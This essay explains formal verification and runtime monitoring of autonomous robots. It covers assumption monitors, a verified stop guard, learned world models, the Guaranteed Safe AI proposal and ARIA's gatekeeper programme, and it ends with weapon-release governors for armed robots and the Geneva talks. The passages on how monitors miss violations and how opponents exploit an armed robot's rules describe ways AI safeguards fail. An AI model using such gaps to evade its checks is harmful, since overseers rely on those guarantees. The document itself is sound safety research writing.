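In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues let engineers write the assumptions in near-English sentences, such as "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe". They also added a second case, a simulated Mars rover that patrols four points while moving its mast and arm.

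| Case | Search without assumptions | Search with assumptions | Monitor's average time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 minutes | 2,947 states, 4.5 minutes | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Mars rover | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 seconds | 0.68 milliseconds |

The monitor barely changed the program's memory use, and its time per event did not grow as the run got longer. Checking a proof's assumptions this way takes very little computation compared with a search that crashes.

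The 2021 cruise control example also assumes that the driver must accelerate before the system can hold the belief that the car is at the speed limit. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit, but the assumption fails in ordinary use because a cruise control can accelerate the car itself. The proof therefore leaves out runs in which the system reaches the limit without the driver's help, even though doing so is its main job. The monitor would raise an alarm on the first such run, so a few minutes of driving would expose a mistake that a reader could easily miss.

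### After an alarm

If an alarm goes off during testing, the engineers can correct the assumption and run the model checker again. If one goes off once the system is in use, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person, switching to a failsafe system or having the system reason about whether it is still safe.

A monitor can raise an alarm when there is no danger. For example, a driver who presses both pedals breaks an assumption but may not cause a crash. Ferrando and colleagues leave separating harmless violations from serious ones to later work. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) offers a partial solution for systems that perceive the world through a neural network. Software first checks that the rest of the system would be safe with perfect perception. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs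 that still guarantees safety, and a monitor checks the outputs against it. An alarm then means that the safety guarantee no longer holds. If an engineer had guessed the assumption instead, it may have been too strict, and the alarm could be false.

It also helps to know which assumption failed. The monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) returns a list of the violated assumptions so that the recovery can address them. If the rover's mast has jammed, for example, the rover can try again or carry on without pictures. *Agents as Software* (2026), which is about software agents, lists similar remedies: block the next action, ask for missing evidence, refresh the agent's information or make a new plan. But it warns that some violations "cross a point of no return", which for the person near the hole may come only a second or two after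 the alarm.

A robot that stops as a failsafe can still let someone come to harm. In Winfield's example with four actions, standing still lets the person fall in and ties for the worst score. A robot that stopped whenever its predictions looked doubtful would fail to help people in the situations that are hardest to predict. Calling out a warning would be a better fallback, because it works without an exact prediction of where anyone will be. Designers should also verify the fallback without the assumptions used in the main proof, since an alarm during operation means that at least one of them is false. A fallback with one or two rules would probably be small enough for AJPF to check without those assumptions.

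### What a monitor misses

These monitors check the events that the robot's software reports. If the cameras fail to detect a person without a marker, the software reports nothing about that person, and the monitor raises no alarm. Adding more assumptions would not help unless a different sensor detected the person.

Missing data causes a related problem because a standard monitor cannot distinguish a false event from one that is absent from its input, according to *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024). *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes monitors that can handle imprecise or missing values, and applies them to car emissions tests and heart-rate data. If the NAO's reading placed a person between 1.4 and 1.6 metres from danger, such a monitor could report that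 it cannot determine whether the person is beyond the 1.5-metre threshold. A standard monitor that received only the middle value would give a definite answer that the reading does not support.

A monitor may also react late when an expected event fails to happen. When Ferrando and colleagues jammed the rover's mast, the monitor raised no alarm until the rover issued its next command, which was to turn its wheels. If the rover had waited for the mast before doing anything else, the monitor might never have raised the alarm. A time limit would fix this, and versions of the notation with timing already exist.

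A monitor that has raised no alarms provides weaker evidence than a proof. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) explains that a monitor can find a violation of an "always" property but can never confirm that the property holds, because the next event might break it. For example, a year without alarms supports the assumption that people give way to robots, but someone could still fail to do so later.

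Predictions about actions that the robot did not take are the hardest to check. In each cycle, the e-puck engine simulated 30 actions and the robot carried out one, so at least 29 sets of predictions were never tested. If the robot steps in and the person turns aside, nobody can tell from that run whether the person would have avoided the hole anyway. *If At First You Don't Succeed* shows that two runs of the same system can reveal violations that no single run can. Researchers could put the robots back in the same positions in a laboratory and try the other action, but they could not repeat a run in which a real person was in danger.

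Even a correct alarm can come too late to help. If somebody walking past the hole at 1.4 metres per second turns towards it from a metre away, they will reach it in about 0.7 seconds. A monitor like Ferrando's could process the change in under a millisecond, but a NAO walking at 0.04 metres per second would move less than 3 centimetres in the time left.

### A verified guard for unverified software

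In Safe-ROS, the design behind the nuclear inspection robot with the 5-centimetre rule, the verified stop agent acts as a guard. Benjumea and colleagues left the navigation software unverified because AJPF cannot check the probabilistic methods it uses to locate the robot and plan its path.

A small relay program sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It passes on every speed command until the guard requests a stop, then sends a speed of zero instead. The team modelled the relay in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved both behaviours for every possible command. The robot itself runs a Python version of the relay.

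The team first tried the system in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The guard stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to avoid planning paths through unsafe areas. The guard still intervened several times. The team gives no counts, but the result supports their view that this navigation software needs supervision.

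The printed model of the relay has a gap that the proof does not reveal. A stop request only sets a flag, and the relay does not send a speed of zero until the next command arrives from the navigation software. If that software froze while the robot was moving, the modelled relay would send nothing, yet both proved properties would still hold. The motor controller may have its own time limit for such cases, but the proof does not cover it.

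The guard and the navigation software also share a computer and a laser scanner. Both use a two-dimensional scan that other software extracts from the scanner's three-dimensional data. If the extraction leaves out an overhanging shelf, neither program can avoid it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the sharing and say that a final version should use separate processors and duplicate sensors.

Safe-ROS avoids most of the difficulty of prediction because its guard needs only the current distance to the nearest obstacle. This suits rules about what a robot must not do, such as driving into things. A guard that had to stop someone from falling into a hole would need to predict where the person was going, so it would depend on a world model, as the NAO does.

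### Testing a world model in advance

Engineers can compare simulated runs with real ones before anyone relies on the robot. Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers checked 20 requirements for a robotic arm designed to catch space debris, both in simulation and on a physical test rig. Monitors detected deliberately introduced faults, and the physical tests revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

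The most useful measurement for the NAO would be the distance between each predicted position and the real one. In most of its demonstrations, the half-metre margin was sure to cover prediction errors of up to 25 centimetres, provided that a safe enough task was available. To be 95% confident that fewer than one prediction in a hundred has a larger error, engineers would need 299 independent trials without one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Bremner and colleagues describe only five demonstrations. The trials would also have to involve people like those the robot will meet, because even a thousand trials with a stand-in programmed to stop half a metre away would not measure how well the robot predicts pedestrians' movements.

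Trials usually narrow a number down to a range, so it makes sense to prove results for the whole range. In an invented version of the hole scenario, the person turns aside with probability *p* when the robot steps in. If they turn aside, the score is 4 for a collision. If they don't, they are bumped and fall in anyway, for a score of 14. Carrying on always scores 10. The expected score for stepping in is

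4p + 14(1 − p) = 14 − 10p

which is lower than 10 whenever p is above 0.4. If trials put p between 0.5 and 0.8, stepping in has the lower expected score for every value in the range, and the engineers do not need to know the exact one. If the range is 0.3 to 0.8, neither action is best throughout. A cautious designer might then choose the action with the better worst case. That is carrying on, which scores 10, against 11 for stepping in when p is 0.3. The robot would let the person fall for certain because a rescue might not work, so "be cautious" is an ethical decision as well as a technical one.

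Probabilistic model checkers can do the same for longer chains of events. The PRISM results for the grid depend on the assumption that each person moves with a probability of exactly 0.5, which nobody had measured. Recent versions of PRISM also accept ranges of probabilities and return the lowest and highest probability of the outcome. If the robot has a 0.9 to 0.95 probability of arriving in time, and the person then has a 0.5 to 0.8 probability of turning aside, the probability of a rescue is between 0.45 and 0.76.

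The engineers must also decide whether an unknown probability is the same every time. Suppose two people each turn aside with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. If the probability is the same for both, the chance that exactly one of them turns aside is at most 0.5. If it can differ, the chance can reach 0.62, with a probability of 0.3 for one person and 0.8 for the other.

Using a range of values for p protects against a wrong estimate, but not against an outcome missing from the model. If people sometimes trip over the robot and the model doesn't include tripping, its predictions will be wrong whatever the value of p.

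### World models learned from data

Developers now often train a world model on recorded experience instead of writing a simulator by hand. A trained model could predict how people move more realistically than a simulator that assumes they walk in straight lines, but a large neural network is far harder to model check than a few rules.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that agents learn models in a form that a model checker can analyse. Each model would have a measured *abstraction error*, a bound on how far its probabilities and rewards can differ from those of the real environment. Researchers have already learned models with such measurements, but Delgrange says current estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment.

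Suppose that at every step, the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most ε. Each step can add at most ε to the total error, so after T steps, the predicted probability of any event is wrong by at most Tε. The Bristol engine simulated 10 seconds ahead in 20 half-second steps. With ε at 0.01, the true collision risk could be as high as 21% when the model predicts 1%. To keep the true risk less than one percentage point above the prediction, ε would have to be below 0.0005.

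The error also varies from place to place. Delgrange imagines a warehouse delivery robot that has learned mostly from the main corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never encountered use that route. Delgrange wants the robot to update its error estimates as it works, and the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of all the models consistent with the data and accepts a new way of acting only if it is an improvement under all of them. This extends proofs that cover a range of values to proofs that cover a set of whole models, but Delgrange notes that the existing methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

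If a corridor is blocked, a language model would write a new world model as a short program, for example in PRISM's input language. A model checker would test the program and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments with the complete system.

Some learned agents have no separate world model for engineers to inspect, only behaviour that implies one. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any imperfect agent of this kind does far worse than the best possible agent on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify one *transition* at a time, by certifying the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

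The method infers the agent's estimate of the probability of success from its choices. Suppose the agent will try an action nine times, and each try has a true chance of success of 0.72. The agent can aim for exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and its first action reveals which goal it has chosen. The higher goal is more likely whenever the chance of success is above (r + 1)/10, so a perfect agent prefers 7 successes to either 6 or 8. The method takes the first r at which the agent chooses the lower goal, here 7, and estimates the probability as (7 + 0.5)/10 = 0.75.

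For n attempts, a true probability p, and an agent whose success rate on these goals is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, Lu and colleagues prove that

|estimate − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With nine attempts and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.05. If δ is 0.05, the limit rises to about 0.067. With 99 attempts, it falls to about 0.017, but adding more attempts never removes the second term.

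The certification algorithm needs the true probability as an input, which is its main limitation. It issues a certificate only if that value falls within the range implied by the agent's choices. Engineers can therefore use it to check what an agent has learned against facts they already have, but somebody must still measure how often people turn aside for a robot. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, and a care home is far from meeting those conditions. In practice, the theorem helps engineers concentrate on the few transitions that matter most, since an agent that predicts well beside the hole may still be useful even if it predicts badly in an empty corridor.

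### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a similar combination for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

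AJPF's proofs cover only a robot's choices. A guaranteed safe AI proof would cover outcomes, but only if the world model is good enough.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this only moves the problem, since developers still have to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly which threats concern them. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

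Supporters reply that a useful guarantee does not need a perfectly accurate model, citing aircraft controllers as an example. They also suggest monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a safe mode. Ferrando and colleagues built such a monitor, but they recommended a failsafe without building one. A monitor would still miss errors that no sensor detects, and in some situations the robot would have no safe mode to switch to.

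A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that allows for everything people might do. For movement alone, this is fairly easy. If nobody in a building can move faster than 3 metres per second, a model that allows each person to go anywhere within 3 metres in the next second covers every possible movement. A robot could use it to prove that a planned movement will not bring it into contact with anyone during that second. But the same model also allows the person near the hole to dodge the robot every time, so the robot could never use it to prove that stepping in will save them. Such broad models are much better suited to proving that a robot will not cause harm than that it will prevent harm.

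The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has changed direction twice. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2025) backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs. One goal was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks from other AI agents. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees.

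In late 2025, the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed the machine learning. In an interview published that November, the programme's leadership said they now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team (ARIA, 2025). That expectation is reasonable for writing models and proofs, but better language models will not by themselves provide measurements of how residents react to a robot in a corridor.

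ARIA put more effort into the programme's first technical area, which develops tools for modelling and proof. It also moved the main focus of the applied work from physical systems to cybersecurity, according to a later update, *Safeguarded AI*. Guarantees should be easier to obtain in cybersecurity because a program's code gives modellers an exact starting point, which they lack for a pedestrian. The programme is now less likely to establish whether the approach works for robots that move among people.

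## Could such proofs support the use of armed robots?

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assumed in 2013 that their unmanned aircraft would do only civilian work, so its ranked concerns did not have to cover attacks. Other researchers have designed software that decides whether a robot may fire. These designs also use explicit rules, so the same tools could prove that an armed robot follows them, although such a proof might be much less useful on a battlefield.

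### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype *ethical governor* they had built with US Army funding. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. This ethical layer only acts on attacks proposed by the robot's controller, which it either allows or replaces with a nonlethal response. The formal condition is that the robot never carries out a response in the set of unethical lethal responses.

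The governor works from two lists. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and state when the robot must attack. The test is:

permit(attack) = no prohibition applies ∧ at least one obligation applies

The robot must also be authorised to use lethal force, and its certainty about the target's identity must exceed a threshold set before the mission.

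If an attack passes, the governor searches for a way to carry it out with limited damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and evaluates each position from which the aircraft could release it. It rejects positions that violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest predicted collateral damage, meaning casualties and damaged buildings. If that damage is too high for the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5, the governor tries a less effective weapon. Low collateral damage is acceptable for a target rated 2, and any amount is acceptable for a target rated 5. Arkin's team call these values purely hypothetical.

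They tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

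The two scenarios demonstrate that the governor can block one attack and adjust another. Arkin's team did not prove that it never permits a forbidden attack. AJPF could probably check that property, because the permission rule needs only a few yes/no beliefs:

□( A(governor, permit) → B(governor, identified) ∧ B(governor, required) ∧ ¬B(governor, prohibited) )

Unlike the NAO's ethical layer, the governor needs only a veto, because holding fire is always available and prevents any forbidden attack.

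A check could also expose a possible fault in the printed algorithm, which tests whether a target has surrendered or is wounded only after a prohibition has blocked the attack. If no prohibition covered people who surrender, the governor could permit an attack on someone whose surrender it had recorded. Any list based on the laws of war should include such a prohibition, but the team's printed examples do not include one. Checking the scenario property that the governor never permits an attack on someone it has recorded as having surrendered would show whether this can happen.

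That property would not cover gaps in the governor's information. The prohibition on attacking cultural property applies only if that information places the target near a landmark. If a cemetery is missing from the governor's map, the prohibition does not apply, just as if no cemetery were there. A safer rule would require positive evidence that no protected site is nearby. The governor would still have to identify its targets correctly, and Arkin's team list accurate identification in the confusion of war as a major assumption of their research.

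### Checking a navy's orders

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, use a method that begins with the orders a commander gives to an unmanned vessel, as described in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020). Raytheon Missiles & Defense, a weapons manufacturer, funded the work and employed one of its three authors.

A planner divides a mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, and the orders specify what the vessel does next in each case. For example, if the vessel fails to deploy, it moves to a troubleshooting phase, and after an exception it may hold and wait for instructions. The planner translates the orders into an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines the parts of a mission and how they may relate. Standard software checks the result for contradictions and ambiguities. The team then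 rehearses the mission in simulation and revises the orders until they are ready to use.

They developed four test missions, each of which corresponds to a level of qualification for the vessel:

| Mission | The vessel's task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Help to recover a sailor, close to the ship | 1: lifesaving, in close coordination with the commander |
| Lifeboat tracking | Find and follow a drifting lifeboat and relay messages | 2: lifesaving, far from the commander |
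| Pirate attack | Overtake pirates seizing a merchant ship, warn them, and use lethal force if necessary | 3: lethal force allowed, with restraint over a long mission |
| Hospital ship decoy | Respond to a warship's signals coming from a hospital ship | 4: lethal force allowed where an enemy is trying to deceive |

In the last mission, an enemy has made the hospital ship appear to be a warship. Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders. Under the first, the vessel immediately launches a swarm of robots against friendly or neutral shipping, which the team call a war crime. Under the second, a person must confirm what the ship is and authorise lethal force, which prevents the mistaken counterattack.

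The comparison is a good argument for human confirmation but a weaker one for checking orders for consistency, because an order to strike back at any ship that transmits like a warship contains no contradiction. A consistency check would reject that order only if the planners had already added a rule requiring confirmation. The important step was deciding to include that rule, after somebody had imagined the deception.

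Showing that orders are consistent also doesn't show that the vessel's software will carry them out. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* expresses the hope that checked orders will give commanders confidence that a system will do what they tell it to and nothing they forbid, but that confidence requires evidence about the program too. The missions' simple structure makes that evidence easier to get. A mission with five phases in a row and three possible results for each has at most 3⁵ = 243 runs, so engineers could test every one, or model check the program that follows the chart.

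A further difficulty is that the vessel may be unable to communicate, because an enemy is jamming the link or because it is under water. The project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, promises ethical supervision "without constant communications", but at level 4 the vessel needs a person to confirm the target and has to hold fire if it cannot reach anyone. Engineers could prove that it would always do so, but a commander might then be unwilling to rely on it for defence.

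According to the same website, telling friends from enemies and neutrals is much simpler at sea than on land. This is plausible, since the sea has fewer people and places to hide. But in the project's hardest mission, the central problem is mistaking a hospital ship for a warship.

### Least harmful by what measure?

The property that AJPF checked for the consequence engine does not carry over directly to combat. A robot that gave people top priority would refuse any attack that might harm a civilian, unless it predicted at least as much harm to civilians from holding fire. The laws of war, by contrast, allow some harm to civilians, but forbid an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

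Arkin's governor follows the law in this respect and does not always choose the least harmful weapon. In the team's invented figures, the 500-pound bomb has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and can hurt them only within 20 feet. The aircraft carried four missiles. If their chances are independent, firing all four would stop the convoy with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, and would probably spare the taxi. The governor does not evaluate this option because the bomb comes first on its list and the predicted damage is acceptable. To prove that the governor chooses correctly, someone would first have to decide whether raising the chance of stopping the convoy by 31 percentage points justifies the risk to the people in the taxi.

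A world model for combat would also have to represent facts that cameras do not record. Carrying a rifle doesn't make somebody a combatant, since farmers and police officers carry them too. A combatant who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at that moment, and the robot has to detect the change. The Bristol simulators modelled people as continuing to walk in a straight line, which poorly predicts how a crowd moves under fire. Frightened drivers may speed up at a checkpoint, as an attacker would. The number of civilians an attack would kill depends on who is inside nearby buildings, and the robot usually cannot see them.

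The largest difference in war is that an enemy wants the robot to make mistakes, whereas nobody near the hole was trying to fool the e-pucks. An opponent who knows the robot's rules can use them to prevent an attack or provoke one. Fighters could meet in cemeteries because the governor will not attack them there, or they could make a hospital ship transmit like a warship so that their enemy attacks it. People exploit human soldiers' rules in the same ways, but soldiers may become suspicious if funerals become unusually frequent, while a verified program will respond to the same inputs in the same way every time. Readable rules help regulators inspect a care robot, but in an armed robot they would also help an opponent who obtained a copy.

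### The wrong vehicle

Suppose an armed robot guards six soldiers at a checkpoint. A minibus with twelve passengers approaches too fast because the driver has not seen the sign. The robot's image recognition mislabels the minibus as a vehicle bomb with no civilians on board. The robot's first priority is to avoid civilian deaths and its second is to avoid deaths on its own side. It does not count the deaths of attackers.

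| Action | Predicted civilian deaths | Predicted soldiers' deaths | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at the vehicle | 0 | 0 | Twelve civilians die |
| Fire a warning shot | 0 | 2 | The driver stops, nobody is hurt |
| Hold fire | 0 | 6 | The driver stops late, nobody is hurt |

The robot fires, and the guarantee about its choice holds because no other action ranks better according to the robot's predictions. Arkin's governor would also permit the attack if the label was certain enough, no prohibition appeared to apply, and the rules of engagement required soldiers to stop vehicle bombs.

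Raising the certainty threshold might not prevent this. Suppose the recognition software labels 95% of bombs and 95% of harmless vehicles correctly, and one vehicle in a hundred at this checkpoint carries a bomb. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it will correctly label 95 of the 100 bombs and wrongly label 495 of the 9,900 harmless vehicles as bombs. About 84% of the vehicles it labels as bombs are therefore harmless. If the software reports its general accuracy as its certainty, it will report 95% certainty each time.

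A robot given these figures could make better choices using the same ranking. If every harmless vehicle carried twelve people, firing at a labelled vehicle would kill about ten civilians on average, while holding fire would lead to the death of about one soldier, so the robot would hold fire. But somebody has to estimate how many vehicles carry bombs, and an enemy can change that number overnight. If half of the vehicles carried bombs, for example, 95% of the labels would be correct.

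Whether the attack on the minibus was unlawful depends mostly on what people did beforehand. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander who knowingly relied on software that is wrong about five times out of six would have a poor defence, and a proof that the robot ranked its options correctly would not improve it. If the commander had good reason to trust the label, a court might find no crime, even though the robot killed twelve people who posed no threat and a warning shot would have stopped the bus.

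### What a proof could contribute

Supporters of verification can reply that soldiers also misidentify vehicles, and that a proof would at least rule out some other ways of killing the wrong people. For example, a program might ignore a surrender because two events arrived together, or fire after a commander has withdrawn permission. Model checking is good at finding such mistakes. The governor also produces a readable description of the constraint that blocked an attack. If it kept similar records of the attacks it permitted, investigators could use them as they would the NAO's data recorder, and would have a more exact account than most soldiers could give of a decision made under fire.

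The case against is that commanders and politicians may take "verified" to mean that the weapon has been shown to obey the law. Many of the law's demands, such as telling civilians from combatants, depend on the robot understanding the situation, and the proofs assume that it does. An army that trusted a verified robot more might also send it into crowded places where it would otherwise have sent soldiers or nobody, which could leave civilians worse off even if the proof was valid.

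How much a proof is worth therefore depends on which rule it covers. It is worth most for rules whose inputs a robot can establish without judging people: fire only inside this area, only before this time and only after a person has confirmed this target. For the hospital ship, the property would be:

□( A(vessel, fire) → B(vessel, confirmed_by_person) )

Engineers would still need to protect the clock, the positioning system and the confirmation message from interference, but they have established ways to test these. The proof would be much less useful for a rule such as "never attack civilians". AJPF could check that rule only in the form "never attack anyone the robot believes to be a civilian", which the robot at the checkpoint obeyed.

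An operator who has to confirm each target may approve one without looking closely after seeing the robot identify a hundred correctly, a tendency known as automation bias. Telling operators that the robot's decisions are "mathematically proved" would probably make this bias worse.

### Weapons reviews and the talks in Geneva

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but the 2023 version of its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for thorough verification of software and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A proof about the decision program could count towards the verification, but it would not replace the tests.

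More specific international rules exist only in draft. A group of government experts has been writing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) asks states to do four things that bear on verification:

- review the legality of autonomous weapons before adopting them
- repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects
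- ensure human judgement and control, suited to the context, throughout the weapon's life
- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and its likely effects in different circumstances, partly through testing and evaluation

If a manufacturer replaced the software that recognises vehicles, a proof about the decision program would be of little use in the new review, because the proof would still hold even if the new software confused minibuses with bombs.

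According to a UN transcript of the group's last session in 2026, a speaker presenting changes to the draft said it now required a weapon's effects to be predictable as well as its operation. A proof about the decision program can help only with the operation. In another transcript, a delegation supports the draft's provisions on reliability, traceability and automation bias, and its statement that accountability cannot pass to machines. Governments disagree about how much difference the wording on human control would make. Turkey said, according to a third transcript, that this wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

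The group's mandate to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025) left open whether the result would be binding. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's report understated its progress, but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

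The convention's review conference in November was responsible for the decision. Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027, and that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed completing one by 2028. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

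The convention works by consensus, so the conference compromised. On 21 November it gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. States will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is complete (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Some observers and former military officials now suggest moving the talks outside the convention, where a single government could not block a treaty.
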